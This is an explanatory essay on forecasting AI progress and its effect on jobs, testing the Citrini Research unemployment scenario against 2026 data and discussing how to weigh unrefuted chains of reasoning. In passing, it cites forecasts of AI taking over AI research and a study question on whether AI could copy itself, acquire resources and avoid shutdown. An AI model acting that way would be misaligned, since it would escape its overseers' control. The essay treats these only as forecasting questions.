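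### Forecasts of what AI can do

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for specialists and for "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. One question was whether an AI system would reach the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by 2025. The specialists gave this an 8.6% chance. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance, and their typical date for it was 2035. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold.

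The tournament also had questions about three sets of test problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to results as good as those AI achieved, and the specialists gave 24.6%. The tournament closed weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and language models improved faster than either group expected. This affected all four forecasts, so they aren't four separate mistakes.

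In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict AI's best score on a set of competition mathematics problems. The best score was then about 7%, and the forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022. It reached 50.3%, a level they had not expected until 2025.

Over a longer period, the optimists look worse. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 39 years after the prediction. Someone who said "not that fast" in 1958 was right, but would have been wrong to conclude in 1968 that computers would never beat the champion.

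The choice of questions also favours fast progress. Researchers usually write forecasting questions about tests that AI does badly on but might improve at, and developers then work on those tests because the scores attract attention. Abilities that lack a good test, such as running a department for a year, may improve more slowly without anyone recording a failed forecast.

### Forecasts of what AI will do to jobs

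The best-known forecast that overestimated the speed of AI came from Geoffrey Hinton, whose research laid the foundations of modern AI. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. In 2025 Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training places that year and that radiologists earned an average of $520,000.

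Hinton's remark combined a claim about what AI could do with a claim about radiologists' jobs. AI programs became good at finding particular problems in scans, and American regulators cleared hundreds for sale. But radiologists spend only about a third of their time reading images, according to a study Mousa cites, and hospitals tend to order more scans when reading them becomes quicker. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He could still be right about the direction, but a student who followed his advice in 2016 would have missed a well-paid career.

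Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated the progress of self-driving cars. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something very hard to program. Six years later, Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles with people on board to supervise. Optimists then expected a business to follow quickly, and in April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year. In the spring of 2025, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, was giving about 250,000 paid rides a week with around 1,500 cars. Musk had underestimated how long it takes to make a car safe enough to run without a driver in one city after another.

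A third example was partly misread. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They and their colleagues judged 70 occupations by hand, then used a computer program to extend those judgements to 702. Many people took the estimate to mean that nearly half of all jobs would soon disappear, but American employment has grown by more than 20 million since 2013. Frey and Osborne had estimated which jobs computers could potentially do, "perhaps" within a decade or two, and wrote that they weren't trying to predict how many of those jobs firms would really automate.

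Their actual claim is harder to test, because nobody can observe what a computer could do if no firm tries it. The ranking of occupations is easier to check, and parts of it look odd today. The program gave accountants a 94% probability of being automatable and software developers 4%, yet job advertisements for the two had grown equally fast by spring 2026.

According to Futurum Group's *AI Isn’t Coming for Your Job Yet*, President Johnson set up a national commission in 1964 to determine whether automation would destroy jobs faster than the economy created them, and the commission did not find that it would. The same fear has returned about once a generation.

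People retell these cases because the forecasters were famous and badly wrong, so the cases may make "not that fast" look like a better rule for employment than it is. A forecast that AI would reduce translators' work would get less attention if it came true. Economists have also been too cautious at times. In 1998 Krugman predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet's effect on the economy had been "no greater than the fax machine's." AI's effect on employment is still developing. Futurum Group finds a small but real effect on entry-level workers in a few exposed occupations, and leans towards seeing it as an early sign of something larger.

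### Right direction, wrong date

Some forecasts have been neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. Early in 2026 the team graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. For example, in the scenario AI agents scored 85% on a programming test by mid-2025, but the best actual score by then was about 75%.

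At 65% of the scenario's pace, the superhuman programmer it places 23 months after publication would take 35 months, arriving in about March 2028 instead of March 2027. This assumes the delay stays proportional, but it could be shorter or longer because the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development. People who told Kokotajlo that it would not happen that fast were right, but if they meant that it would take decades, a one-year delay does little to support their view.

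The team graded its own work, and a single year is a short test. Its members also moved their forecasts later during 2025 and then earlier again in an April 2026 revision.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, have also moved both ways. The typical date for the first general AI system came forward by about twenty years between early 2022 and the spring of 2023. During 2025 it moved back by about two years, to around 2033. The expected wait therefore grew by about a year, which gave people who trusted the earlier forecast some reason to slow down their plans. But nobody will know which forecast was better until such a system exists, and the movement partly reflects changes in who took part.

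### The Citrini scenario at the end of 2026

Citrini Research didn't offer its dates as forecasts, but readers can still test them, because the scenario gives dates for many observable events on the way to the crisis. Several of these checkpoints were due by October 2026.

The stock market stayed close to the scenario until then. In the scenario, the S&P 500 "flirted with 8000" by October and the Nasdaq rose above 30,000. The S&P 500 closed at a record on 6 October, about 2% short of 8,000, according to the Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 10/6/2026* (2026). Citrini Research doesn't specify which Nasdaq index it means. The Nasdaq composite was 8% below 30,000 on 6 October. The Nasdaq 100, which covers only the largest companies, was 1.5% below 30,000 in late October, according to prices shown with 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026).

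The economy was also booming, as it is at this stage of the scenario. It grew at an annual pace of 4.3% between July and September, helped by investment in AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More jobs are open, but hiring remains sluggish* (2026). But a boom in 2026 doesn't help anyone decide whether a crisis will follow, because someone who expects AI to make most people richer would have predicted the same boom.

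Job openings are a better test because Citrini Research and its critics expected different results. In the scenario, the October report shows openings falling below 5.5 million, down 15% in a year. That could mean the report published in October, which covers August, or the one covering October, published on 1 December, but actual openings were well above 5.5 million in both months. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026) puts them at 7.2 million in August, and they reached 7.7 million in October, the most since May 2024. EdexLive's *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October* (2026) reports that this was 569,000 more than a year earlier. A 15% fall from the actual level in October 2025 would still have left about 6.1 million.

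Other parts of the labour market look a little more like the scenario. Citrini Research describes hiring as "anemic all year", and employers hired about 100,000 fewer people in October than in September even though they advertised more jobs. The Los Angeles Times describes a market in which workers are mostly secure but job seekers struggle to find work. Anyone whom AI displaces would therefore face a longer search.

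Recent job figures are mixed for the industries most exposed to AI. Financial companies accounted for 75% of October's rise in openings, and professional and business services had the biggest drop in layoffs, according to NDTV Profit's *US Job Openings Rise To Highest Since 2024, Layoffs Drop* (2026). But the layoff rate in the information industry rose to 2.7%, the highest on record apart from the start of the pandemic. That industry includes film studios and telephone companies as well as software publishers, and the figures don't show how many of the layoffs were due to AI.

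### An exact hit for the wrong reason

The scenario includes an invented headline from October 2026 in which ServiceNow's shares fall 18%. Asianet Newsable's *NOW Stock Declines Double Digits After Hours On Earnings Miss* (2026) reports that the shares did fall 18% in after-hours trading on 28 October 2026, following the company's third-quarter results. Boursorama's *ServiceNow se fait étriller suite à ses prévisions* later put the fall at 25%.

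The reasons were different. In the scenario, layoffs at ServiceNow's clients slow its growth in new contracts from 23% to 14%. In the real quarter, ServiceNow (2026) reported that subscription revenue grew by 21% and that contracted revenue due within a year grew by 20.5%. Profits fell short of expectations largely because the company had bought Armis, a cybersecurity firm. The company also disappointed investors by forecasting that growth in contracted revenue would slow to 18.5% in the next quarter.

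A company's total contracted revenue can keep growing quickly for a while after new sales have slowed, so the forecast of 18.5% could be the start of the slowdown that Citrini Research describes. Management blamed early renewals and changes in how it accounts for AI work. Bank of America's analysts found the forecast weak even after allowing for such effects, but attributed this to early difficulties in a new AI business rather than a lasting fall in demand. Citi was more cautious and expects subscriptions to grow by about 18% in 2027.

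ServiceNow cut staff in mid-2026, but far fewer than in the scenario. Ad Hoc News' *ServiceNow’s, Restructuring*, a stock market report, put the layoffs in the hundreds. The company had about 26,000 employees at the end of 2024, so the scenario's 15% cut would have meant around 4,000. Management said it was moving resources towards AI and would leave many vacancies unfilled, which is a mild version of what Citrini Research describes.

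The table also includes the yield on ten-year American government bonds, which is the interest rate the government pays to borrow. In the scenario, the yield drops because investors expect weaker spending. The actual yield at the start of October was one percentage point higher than in the scenario, according to Kiplinger's *S&P 500 Joins Nasdaq in All-Time-High Territory* (2026).

| Claim in the scenario | Outcome by early December 2026 | Source |
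|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 near 8,000 by October | Close: record of 7,819 on 6 October | Associated Press |
| Nasdaq above 30,000 by October | Short on the dates checked: composite at 27,600 on 6 October, Nasdaq 100 at 29,561 in late October | Associated Press, 24/7 Wall St. |
| Job openings below 5.5 million | Missed: 7.2 million in August, 7.7 million in October | Bureau of Labor Statistics, EdexLive |
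| About 1.7 unemployed people per opening | Missed: about 0.9 | NDTV Profit |
| ServiceNow's growth in new contracts slows to 14% | No direct match: contracted revenue due within a year up 20.5% | ServiceNow |
| ServiceNow cuts 15% of its staff | Missed: hundreds of layoffs | Ad Hoc News |
| ServiceNow's shares fall 18% | Happened, mainly for other reasons | Asianet Newsable |
| Postings in software, finance and consulting fall sharply in November and December | Not yet published for the whole period | None yet |
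| Ten-year yield falls from 4.3% to 3.2% over four months | Not due until early 2027: 5.28% on 6 October | Kiplinger |

The rows don't carry equal weight, so counting them is a poor way to score the scenario. The rows on job openings and on unemployed people per opening are nearly the same test, since both depend on the number of openings. The fall in the share price is very weak evidence once we know why it happened. The most informative result is that employers wanted more workers at a time when, in the scenario, they want far fewer.

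### What a missed checkpoint shows

Suppose, for illustration, that a reader first gives a 10% chance to the Citrini crisis arriving on schedule, 30% to it arriving later, and 60% to it never arriving. The reader then learns that job openings haven't collapsed.

If the crisis were on schedule, this news would be surprising, so suppose its probability in that case is 0.1. If the crisis were coming later, openings would probably still be healthy now, so suppose the probability is 0.9. If the crisis were never coming, suppose it is 1. Multiplying each starting figure by the matching probability gives 0.01, 0.27 and 0.60, which add up to 0.88. Dividing each result by 0.88 gives new probabilities that add up to 100%.

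| | Before | Probability of the miss | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis on schedule | 10% | 0.1 | 1% |
| Same crisis later | 30% | 0.9 | 31% |
| No such crisis | 60% | 1.0 | 68% |

The missed dates make the predicted schedule a tenth as likely as before, but they lower the chance of the crisis happening at some point only from 40% to 32%. The chance of a later crisis has gone up slightly. The miss is therefore only weak evidence against the mechanism.

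A defender of the scenario can't keep saying "later" without weakening the claim. Suppose "later" means that the missing collapse in job openings is equally likely to begin in any of the next ten years. If five years pass without it, the 31% falls to about 18%. If the defender refuses to give a period, no number of years without a collapse can count against the claim, so other people can't test it.

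The scenario's next checkpoints, which are mostly financial, include a downgrade of $18 billion of software companies' debt in April 2027, a recession by the second quarter and a wave of software loan defaults in the third. If AI hasn't caused mass layoffs by then, healthy software loans won't show whether mass layoffs would have caused defaults. With ten-year yields above 5%, a software company could also default because its debt has become too expensive, even if it has lost no customers to AI. Defaults would therefore support Citrini Research's explanation only if they were concentrated among companies whose customers had replaced software with AI or cut the staff who used that software.

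A checkpoint that tests the mechanism has to use cases where the supposed cause has already occurred, whatever the date. Researchers could follow people who lost information-industry jobs because of AI, record what they earned and spent a year later, and check whether late mortgage payments rose in their neighbourhoods. They could also check whether firms with falling sales bought more AI, as the feedback loop requires, or cut their AI budgets along with everything else.

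Researchers could run a similar test of whether layoffs spread from firm to firm by checking whether ServiceNow's clients that have cut staff now pay it less. The company describes its business model as hybrid, and its customers' use of AI agents has risen more than thirteenfold in a year. If clients pay for what the agents do as well as for each human user, a client that dismisses 15% of its staff might reduce its bill by much less than 15%.

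Suppose a study found that most people displaced by AI were back at nearly their old pay within a year. If that result is twice as likely when no crisis is coming as when one is, the reader who had put the chance of a crisis at any date at 32% should lower it to 19%. That is a bigger drop than the missed checkpoint caused, although the study would not test the scenario's dates. A factor of two may be about right, because people find work more easily when few others have been displaced. If the study instead found large and lasting losses of pay even while openings were plentiful, the reader should become more worried about a later crisis, even if the scenario's dates were badly wrong.

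## How much weight should a forecaster give a chain they cannot refute?

A forecaster who can't find a fault in a chain of reasoning should let it change their estimate, but usually by much less than its arithmetic would imply. This is because even a careful reader can miss an important omission, and the chance of that is often larger than their doubt about any single link.

The better a reader is at finding faults in an argument, the more reassuring it is when they find none. Suppose half of all arguments like Citrini Research's have a serious fault. A reader who would notice such a fault one time in five, and finds none, should still think there is a 44% chance that the argument has one. For a specialist who would notice it nine times in ten, the chance is 9%.

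### One model or several

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, sometimes told people that he saw no problem with their reasoning but wasn't placing much weight on it. He explained why in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). Someone who uses sequence thinking splits a decision into questions, makes a best guess on each and accepts whatever follows from that single model. Someone who uses cluster thinking looks at the decision from several perspectives, such as a detailed model, expert opinion and the record of similar plans, and weighs their conclusions against each other. They give more weight to robust perspectives, whose conclusions probably wouldn't change with more information or better thinking, and they don't let a fragile one dominate, however dramatic its conclusion.

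A sequence thinker who gives each of the eight links in the Citrini chain a probability of 0.9 multiplies them to get 43% and takes that as the final estimate. A cluster thinker compares that figure with what happened after earlier machines replaced workers, what economists say, and how many jobs employers are advertising.

Karnofsky discounts long arguments mainly because one missing or badly estimated step can overturn them. His example is the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, the freezing of bodies after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Hanson listed ten propositions that all had to hold and gave each a probability of between 50% and 80%. At 65% each, the chance that all ten hold is about 1.3%, and cryonics might be worth paying for at those odds. But if one of the probabilities should have been one in 100,000, the chance is about one in five million, so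 the first answer was 65,000 times too high even if the other nine estimates were exactly right.

Karnofsky expects unnoticed mistakes to make unusual plans look better than they are, because a plan works only if every step does. In a forecast, such mistakes can make the estimated probability too high or too low, because overlooking another route to the same outcome lowers the estimate. The possibility of an unnoticed mistake is therefore a reason to move the estimate towards the probability that other evidence suggests, which isn't always zero.

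He also asks readers to imagine someone who knows they are drunk and has just thought of a good argument for jumping from a height. Rechecking the argument won't help, because they would be using the same impaired judgement, so they should not jump. A reader who knows nothing about private credit is in a similar but milder position when judging whether software defaults could bring down life insurers.

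Karnofsky still thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, because it is better for discovering things. People who follow an argument without asking whether the conclusion sounds normal can reach truths that conventional wisdom would reject. Other people can also see their assumptions and correct them. He admits that he resisted several ideas at first because they looked like naive chains of logic, and he now considers those ideas extremely important. He recommends sequence thinking for exploring a question and cluster thinking for making the final choice.

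One objection is that people who discount strange conclusions will be late to notice when the world does change. Robert Wiblin made a version of it in a comment on the essay. Suppose scientists discover that the universe is vastly larger than anyone thought. A cluster thinker would not change the ranking of a charity that promotes space settlement, because it already had top marks for potential impact. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinkers fail less often than sequence thinkers but fail in the cases that matter most. Karnofsky disagreed, because he thought sequence thinking also leads to clearly irrational choices.

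The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a mathematics gold medal by 2025 are a good example for Wiblin's view, and Geoffrey Hinton's advice about radiologists is a good one for Karnofsky's, because Hinton reasoned from what AI could do to what hospitals would need and left out most of a radiologist's job.

Cluster thinkers can also fool themselves. Nick Beckstead, another commenter, pointed out that someone with ten arguments can dismiss the refutation of any one because nine remain. The arguments may also depend on one another. A critic might reject the Citrini scenario because earlier machines caused no lasting slump, because most economists doubt it and because investors seem calm. If the economists and investors are relying on the history of earlier machines, all three reasons weaken if AI turns out to be different from those machines.

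### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, expressed the same doubt as a formula. They were examining reports that particle accelerators had almost no chance of destroying the Earth. Any such report calculates a probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound, so the reader has to add the case where it isn't:

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound).

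X is the outcome, and the vertical bar means "given that the argument is". Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed, the total is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

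If a chain ends in a high probability, the correction usually lowers it. Suppose a forecaster thinks the probabilities of the eight Citrini links multiply to 43%, gives a 30% chance that the model behind them is adequate, and puts the outcome at 2% if it isn't. An adequate model must include the forces that decide the result, though it can be imperfect in other ways. The forecaster's estimate is then 0.43 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.70, or about 14%. These inputs are illustrative, and the table changes them one at a time.

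| Input changed | New value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14.3% |
| Chance that the model is adequate (30%) | 10% | 6.1% |
| Chance that the model is adequate (30%) | 60% | 26.6% |
| Probability from the chain (43%) | 17% | 6.5% |
| Probability from the chain (43%) | 66% | 21.2% |
| Probability if the model is inadequate (2%) | 10% | 19.9% |

The formula limits the influence of a fragile argument, much as Karnofsky wanted. If the model has only a 30% chance of being adequate, even a chain of eight certain links would raise the estimate to at most 31%.

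The 30% is the hardest input to justify. Ord and colleagues looked for evidence in journal retraction rates. One statistical model suggested that between 0.1% and 1% of papers in a large medical database would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The true rate of serious flaws must be higher, because many flawed papers are never retracted. But a figure for medical papers is little help in judging a story about the economy in 2028.

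They also suggested judging an argument's theory, model and calculations separately, and gave examples of each going wrong. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the Earth, so he estimated that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. The designers of a 1954 nuclear test expected 4–8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out the decay of one ingredient. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

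In the Citrini scenario, the theory is that an economy can suffer from too little spending for a long time. The model is the particular set of links, and the calculations include working out how much spending each lost job removes. A forecaster might give the theory a 70% chance of being adequate, the model a 45% chance if the theory is adequate, and the calculations 95%. These multiply to 30%, but that figure now rests on three guesses instead of one. If the 45% could reasonably be anywhere from 35% to 55%, the product ranges from 23% to 37% and the final estimate from 12% to 17%.

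A forecaster can also easily count the same doubt twice. Suppose the forecaster has already lowered the probability of the link about weaker spending from 0.9 to 0.6 because new investment might fill the gap. The chance that the model is adequate should then reflect only forces the forecaster hasn't considered.

A second argument for the same conclusion helps if it can be right when the first is wrong. If two independent arguments each have a 70% chance of being unsound, there is a 49% chance that both are unsound. The models by Imas and Chen support part of Citrini Research's case, but they aren't independent of it. All three rely on the owners of capital spending much less of an extra dollar than workers do.

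### Does splitting a question improve a forecast?

The evidence is clearest for forecasts that people make repeatedly. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes experiments in which people predicted a series, such as monthly sales, more accurately after separating its long-term trend from its seasonal pattern. People using one program from 1990 forecast about as well as statistical methods did. But a sales forecaster has years of data on each component, and no comparable data exist for AI unemployment crises.

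For *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024), Gomez, Rios and colleagues asked 96 people in April 2019 to forecast three one-off events. The questions were whether, within 30 days, Theresa May would call an election, Coca-Cola's chief executive would announce a cannabis drink, and Rafael Nadal would play in a hard-court competition. Participants first gave a direct probability for each event. They then estimated how likely success would have to be before the person would act, and how likely success really was. Finally, they answered the original question again.

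Anyone who thought success was likelier than it needed to be should have considered the action more likely than not. About 30% of the direct answers conflicted with the same person's answers about the parts, and nearly 64% of participants contradicted themselves at least once. But only 30% changed their judgements when they answered again. Splitting a question into parts can therefore reveal that a forecaster's beliefs conflict, but the forecaster still has to work out which one to change.

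Gomez and colleagues also mention earlier research by Armstrong that identified the situations in which splitting made forecasts more accurate, but nothing suggests that it always does. Tetlock's experts became less accurate after dividing the future of Canada into many scenarios. A sensible forecaster makes both a direct estimate and a split one, and if they differ widely, looks for the reason before choosing between them.

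Splitting also helps a forecaster find out what to watch. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters about the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They asked each person to name events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate, then wrote 75 forecasting questions based on the answers. Eight skilled forecasters estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would think extinction from AI was if the event did or didn't happen.

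The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much someone should expect the answer to change their forecast. A question about a shocking event scores poorly if the event almost certainly won't happen. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

That comparison relies on eight people, and the websites' questions weren't chosen for how informative they were. The forecasters were also predicting their own reactions, which nobody can check until the events happen or fail to happen. Even the most informative question scored only about 6% of the maximum, which is the score for learning the final outcome itself. That question was whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths and governments would respond ineffectively. We should expect an event so close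 to the outcome to change people's minds.

### Why people who understand each other still disagree

Someone who can't refute an argument may wonder whether a long conversation with someone who believes it would settle it. In the spring of 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, bringing together 11 people who were very worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who weren't. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31.

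The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, so the remaining gap wasn't mainly due to misunderstanding. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to the risk.

Other researchers have had mixed experiences working with opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars in which about 34% said beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

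Much of the disagreement about AI concerned how to treat long arguments. The sceptics distrusted theories with many steps, and thought many things had to go wrong before humanity died out. The worried group thought humanity's survival depended on many things going right. Each side could therefore multiply moderate probabilities and get a low probability for the outcome it already thought unlikely.

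Much of the disagreement was also about speed. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045. When the researchers asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median probability was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Many of the sceptics were therefore objecting to the speed of the change, although the wider range of harms also narrowed the gap.

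The researchers looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and bring the groups closer together. The best one they found was whether independent testers would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair, one from each group, learning the answer would be expected to reduce the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. If the answer was yes, the gap would grow to 30 points, because the worried person would become more worried and the sceptic would barely react. The gap would shrink only if the answer was no. A question about short-term changes in GDP made almost no difference.

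People also find it hard to predict how they will react to news. The researchers asked how people would react if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When worried participants spent about ten minutes on the question, they expected this to be one of the developments that would alarm them most, but when they spent about an hour on it, the median participant expected it to make them less worried.

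*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that forecasters can learn more from a disagreement by putting their own probabilities on the other person's list of steps. A critic who does this with Citrini Research's eight links and gets 1% for the whole chain disagrees about how likely the links are, and can say which ones. If the critic gets 30% but still believes the chance is 1%, they must think the list leaves something out.

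### A forecast from start to finish

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 wants to know how seriously to take the Citrini scenario. All the numbers below are illustrative except the historical unemployment figures.

The forecaster first asks whether American unemployment will reach 10% in at least one month before the end of 2030. The question leaves out AI, ServiceNow and private credit, so the forecast doesn't depend on how the outcome comes about. Anyone worried about displaced workers who find jobs at much lower pay would need a second forecast.

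Three links are enough for the AI route to reach 10% unemployment. AI becomes able to do at least a tenth of the country's work more cheaply than people can, firms then use it to displace a tenth of the labour force over two years, and the people displaced take at least two years, on average, to find new work. In the earlier model of job losses, this adds about 6.3 points to unemployment, which is now a little over 4%. Trouble in prime mortgages would make things worse, but unemployment could reach 10% without it. Other routes to the same outcome include a pandemic, a banking crisis and a collapse in AI investment.

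The forecaster then estimates the probability of each link, assuming the earlier ones have held. Someone who finds the argument persuasive might choose 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, which multiply to about a 50% chance that the whole chain holds, with no deadline yet set.

To add one, the forecaster needs to say how long the links might take. Suppose there is an even chance that AI becomes good and cheap enough within a year, and an even chance that the mass layoffs begin within a year after that. If both waits follow the same exponential pattern as the delays in the six-step story, the layoffs have a 40% chance of beginning by the end of 2028, early enough to finish by the end of 2030. This lowers the estimate to 20%. Moving the deadline one year earlier would reduce the 40% to 15%, and moving it two years later would raise it to 76%.

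The forecaster next weighs the counter-forces that economists raised against the scenario, along with the further job losses from weaker spending, which would push unemployment up. Suppose the forecaster then sees a 60% chance that unemployment still reaches 10%. The overall probability of reaching 10% through the AI route is then about 12%.

The forecaster also has to count the other routes to 10% unemployment. American unemployment has reached that level in three episodes since the monthly record began in 1948: 1982–83, 2009 and 2020. One episode every 26 years or so implies about a 14% chance in any four-year period. The forecaster might lower this to 10%, because unemployment is low now and employers are advertising many jobs. Combining this with the chain's 12% gives a total chance of 1 − 0.88 × 0.90, or about 21%.

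The 21% figure assumes the forecaster's model of the AI route is adequate. If there is only a 30% chance that it is, and the historical 10% is the best guess otherwise, the final estimate is 0.30 × 21% + 0.70 × 10%, or about 13%.

| Stage of the forecast | Running estimate |
|---|---|
| All three AI links hold eventually | 50% |
| They hold in time for the end of 2030 | 20% |
| Counter-forces don't keep unemployment below 10% | 12% |
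| Other routes added | 21% |
| Mixed with history, in case the model is wrong | 13% |

A chain with a 50% chance of holding has therefore raised the forecast from 10% to 13%, although the forecaster never refuted a link. The deadline, the counter-forces and the doubt about the model account for most of the drop from 50% to 13%. A second forecaster who put the chance of an adequate model at 60% instead of 30% would end at about 17%. So would one who kept the 30% but raised the historical estimate from 10% to 15%, because the past contains no AI that can do office work.

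Last, the forecaster names the checkpoint that would change the estimate most. They can compare candidates by assigning a probability that each checkpoint will be met, then deciding what the estimate would be if it is met and if it is not. Those two estimates, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must average to today's 13%.

| News by the end of 2027 | Chance of "yes" | Forecast if yes | Forecast if no | Average change |
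|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment reaches 6% | 15% | 40% | 8% | 8 points |
| A study finds that workers displaced by AI take two years or more to find jobs | 40% | 17% | 10% | 3 points |
| A famous company replaces almost all its office staff with AI | 2% | 20% | 13% | 0.3 points |

One company replacing its staff would attract the most attention, but the forecaster would learn the least from it, because it is unlikely and concerns a single firm. A rise in unemployment to 6% would change the forecast most, but it could have an ordinary cause, and by then many people would already have lost their jobs. The study of displaced workers would change the forecast less, but it would test the AI argument itself and could do so while unemployment was still low.

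A forecaster who says they would raise their estimate on bad news but not lower it on good news has made a mistake in this exercise. If unemployment stays below 6% throughout 2027, this forecaster has to accept an estimate of about 8%.

### When a small chance is enough to act

A person can prepare for something they don't expect to happen. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 5% chance that she will lose her job in an AI slump and have to sell her house at a $100,000 loss. She could avoid having to sell by keeping more of her savings in cash, which would cost her $2,000 in lost returns. The expected loss from a sale is $5,000, so keeping the cash is worthwhile, as it would be at any probability above 2%. Moving to a cheaper house now would also protect her, but it would cost $20,000, so it makes sense only if the probability is above 20%.

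She can keep the cash and still say that the slump probably won't happen. If it doesn't happen, that won't mean she was wrong to prepare, just as people aren't wrong to insure houses that never burn down. Her decision also doesn't give anyone else a reason to raise their forecast.

Many of the sceptics in the study of AI risk reasoned this way. Their estimates were far below those of the worried group, but several still considered the risk too high. One argued that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of most people dying as to a 25% chance.

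This is also where cluster thinking is riskiest. Beckstead gave the example of an action that would be weird, rude and against company policy. He contrasted those three reasons against it with a single uncertain one, that it might cause a nuclear meltdown. Doubt about an argument should lower its probability but doesn't reduce the possible loss, so a decision-maker who counted reasons, or limited the weight of each uncertain one, might give the meltdown too little attention.

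Nobody can avoid using rough probabilities here. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public debate about AI risk, gives the example of the *Challenger* space shuttle. The engineers who worried about its launch had no large statistical trials to rely on, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Choosing to do nothing also requires a judgement about the risk.

The essay considers the objection that if tiny probabilities matter, someone could forbid almost anything by describing a large enough disaster. Ord and colleagues answer a similar worry, that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. They reply that without a plausible way for this to happen, holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two risks cancel out. But the Citrini scenario describes a plausible mechanism, and a chance of several per cent isn't tiny. The objection has more force against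 someone who thinks the chance is one in a billion but demands expensive action because the loss would be enormous.

Governments can also prepare in ways that cost little unless the crisis comes. A law that automatically raises unemployment benefits once unemployment passes 7% would cost almost nothing while unemployment stays at 4%. It would also remove one of the scenario's delays, because Congress wouldn't have to agree on a bill during the crisis.

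The cause of the crisis hardly matters for preparations like these. The manager's cash would help her just as much in an ordinary recession. If she thinks a recession adds a further 4% chance of losing her job and house, the cash protects her against a total risk of 9%. She can set it aside without deciding whether Citrini Research is right. An investor who bets that software companies will default in 2027 does have to decide, and can lose the money even if the defaults come a year later.
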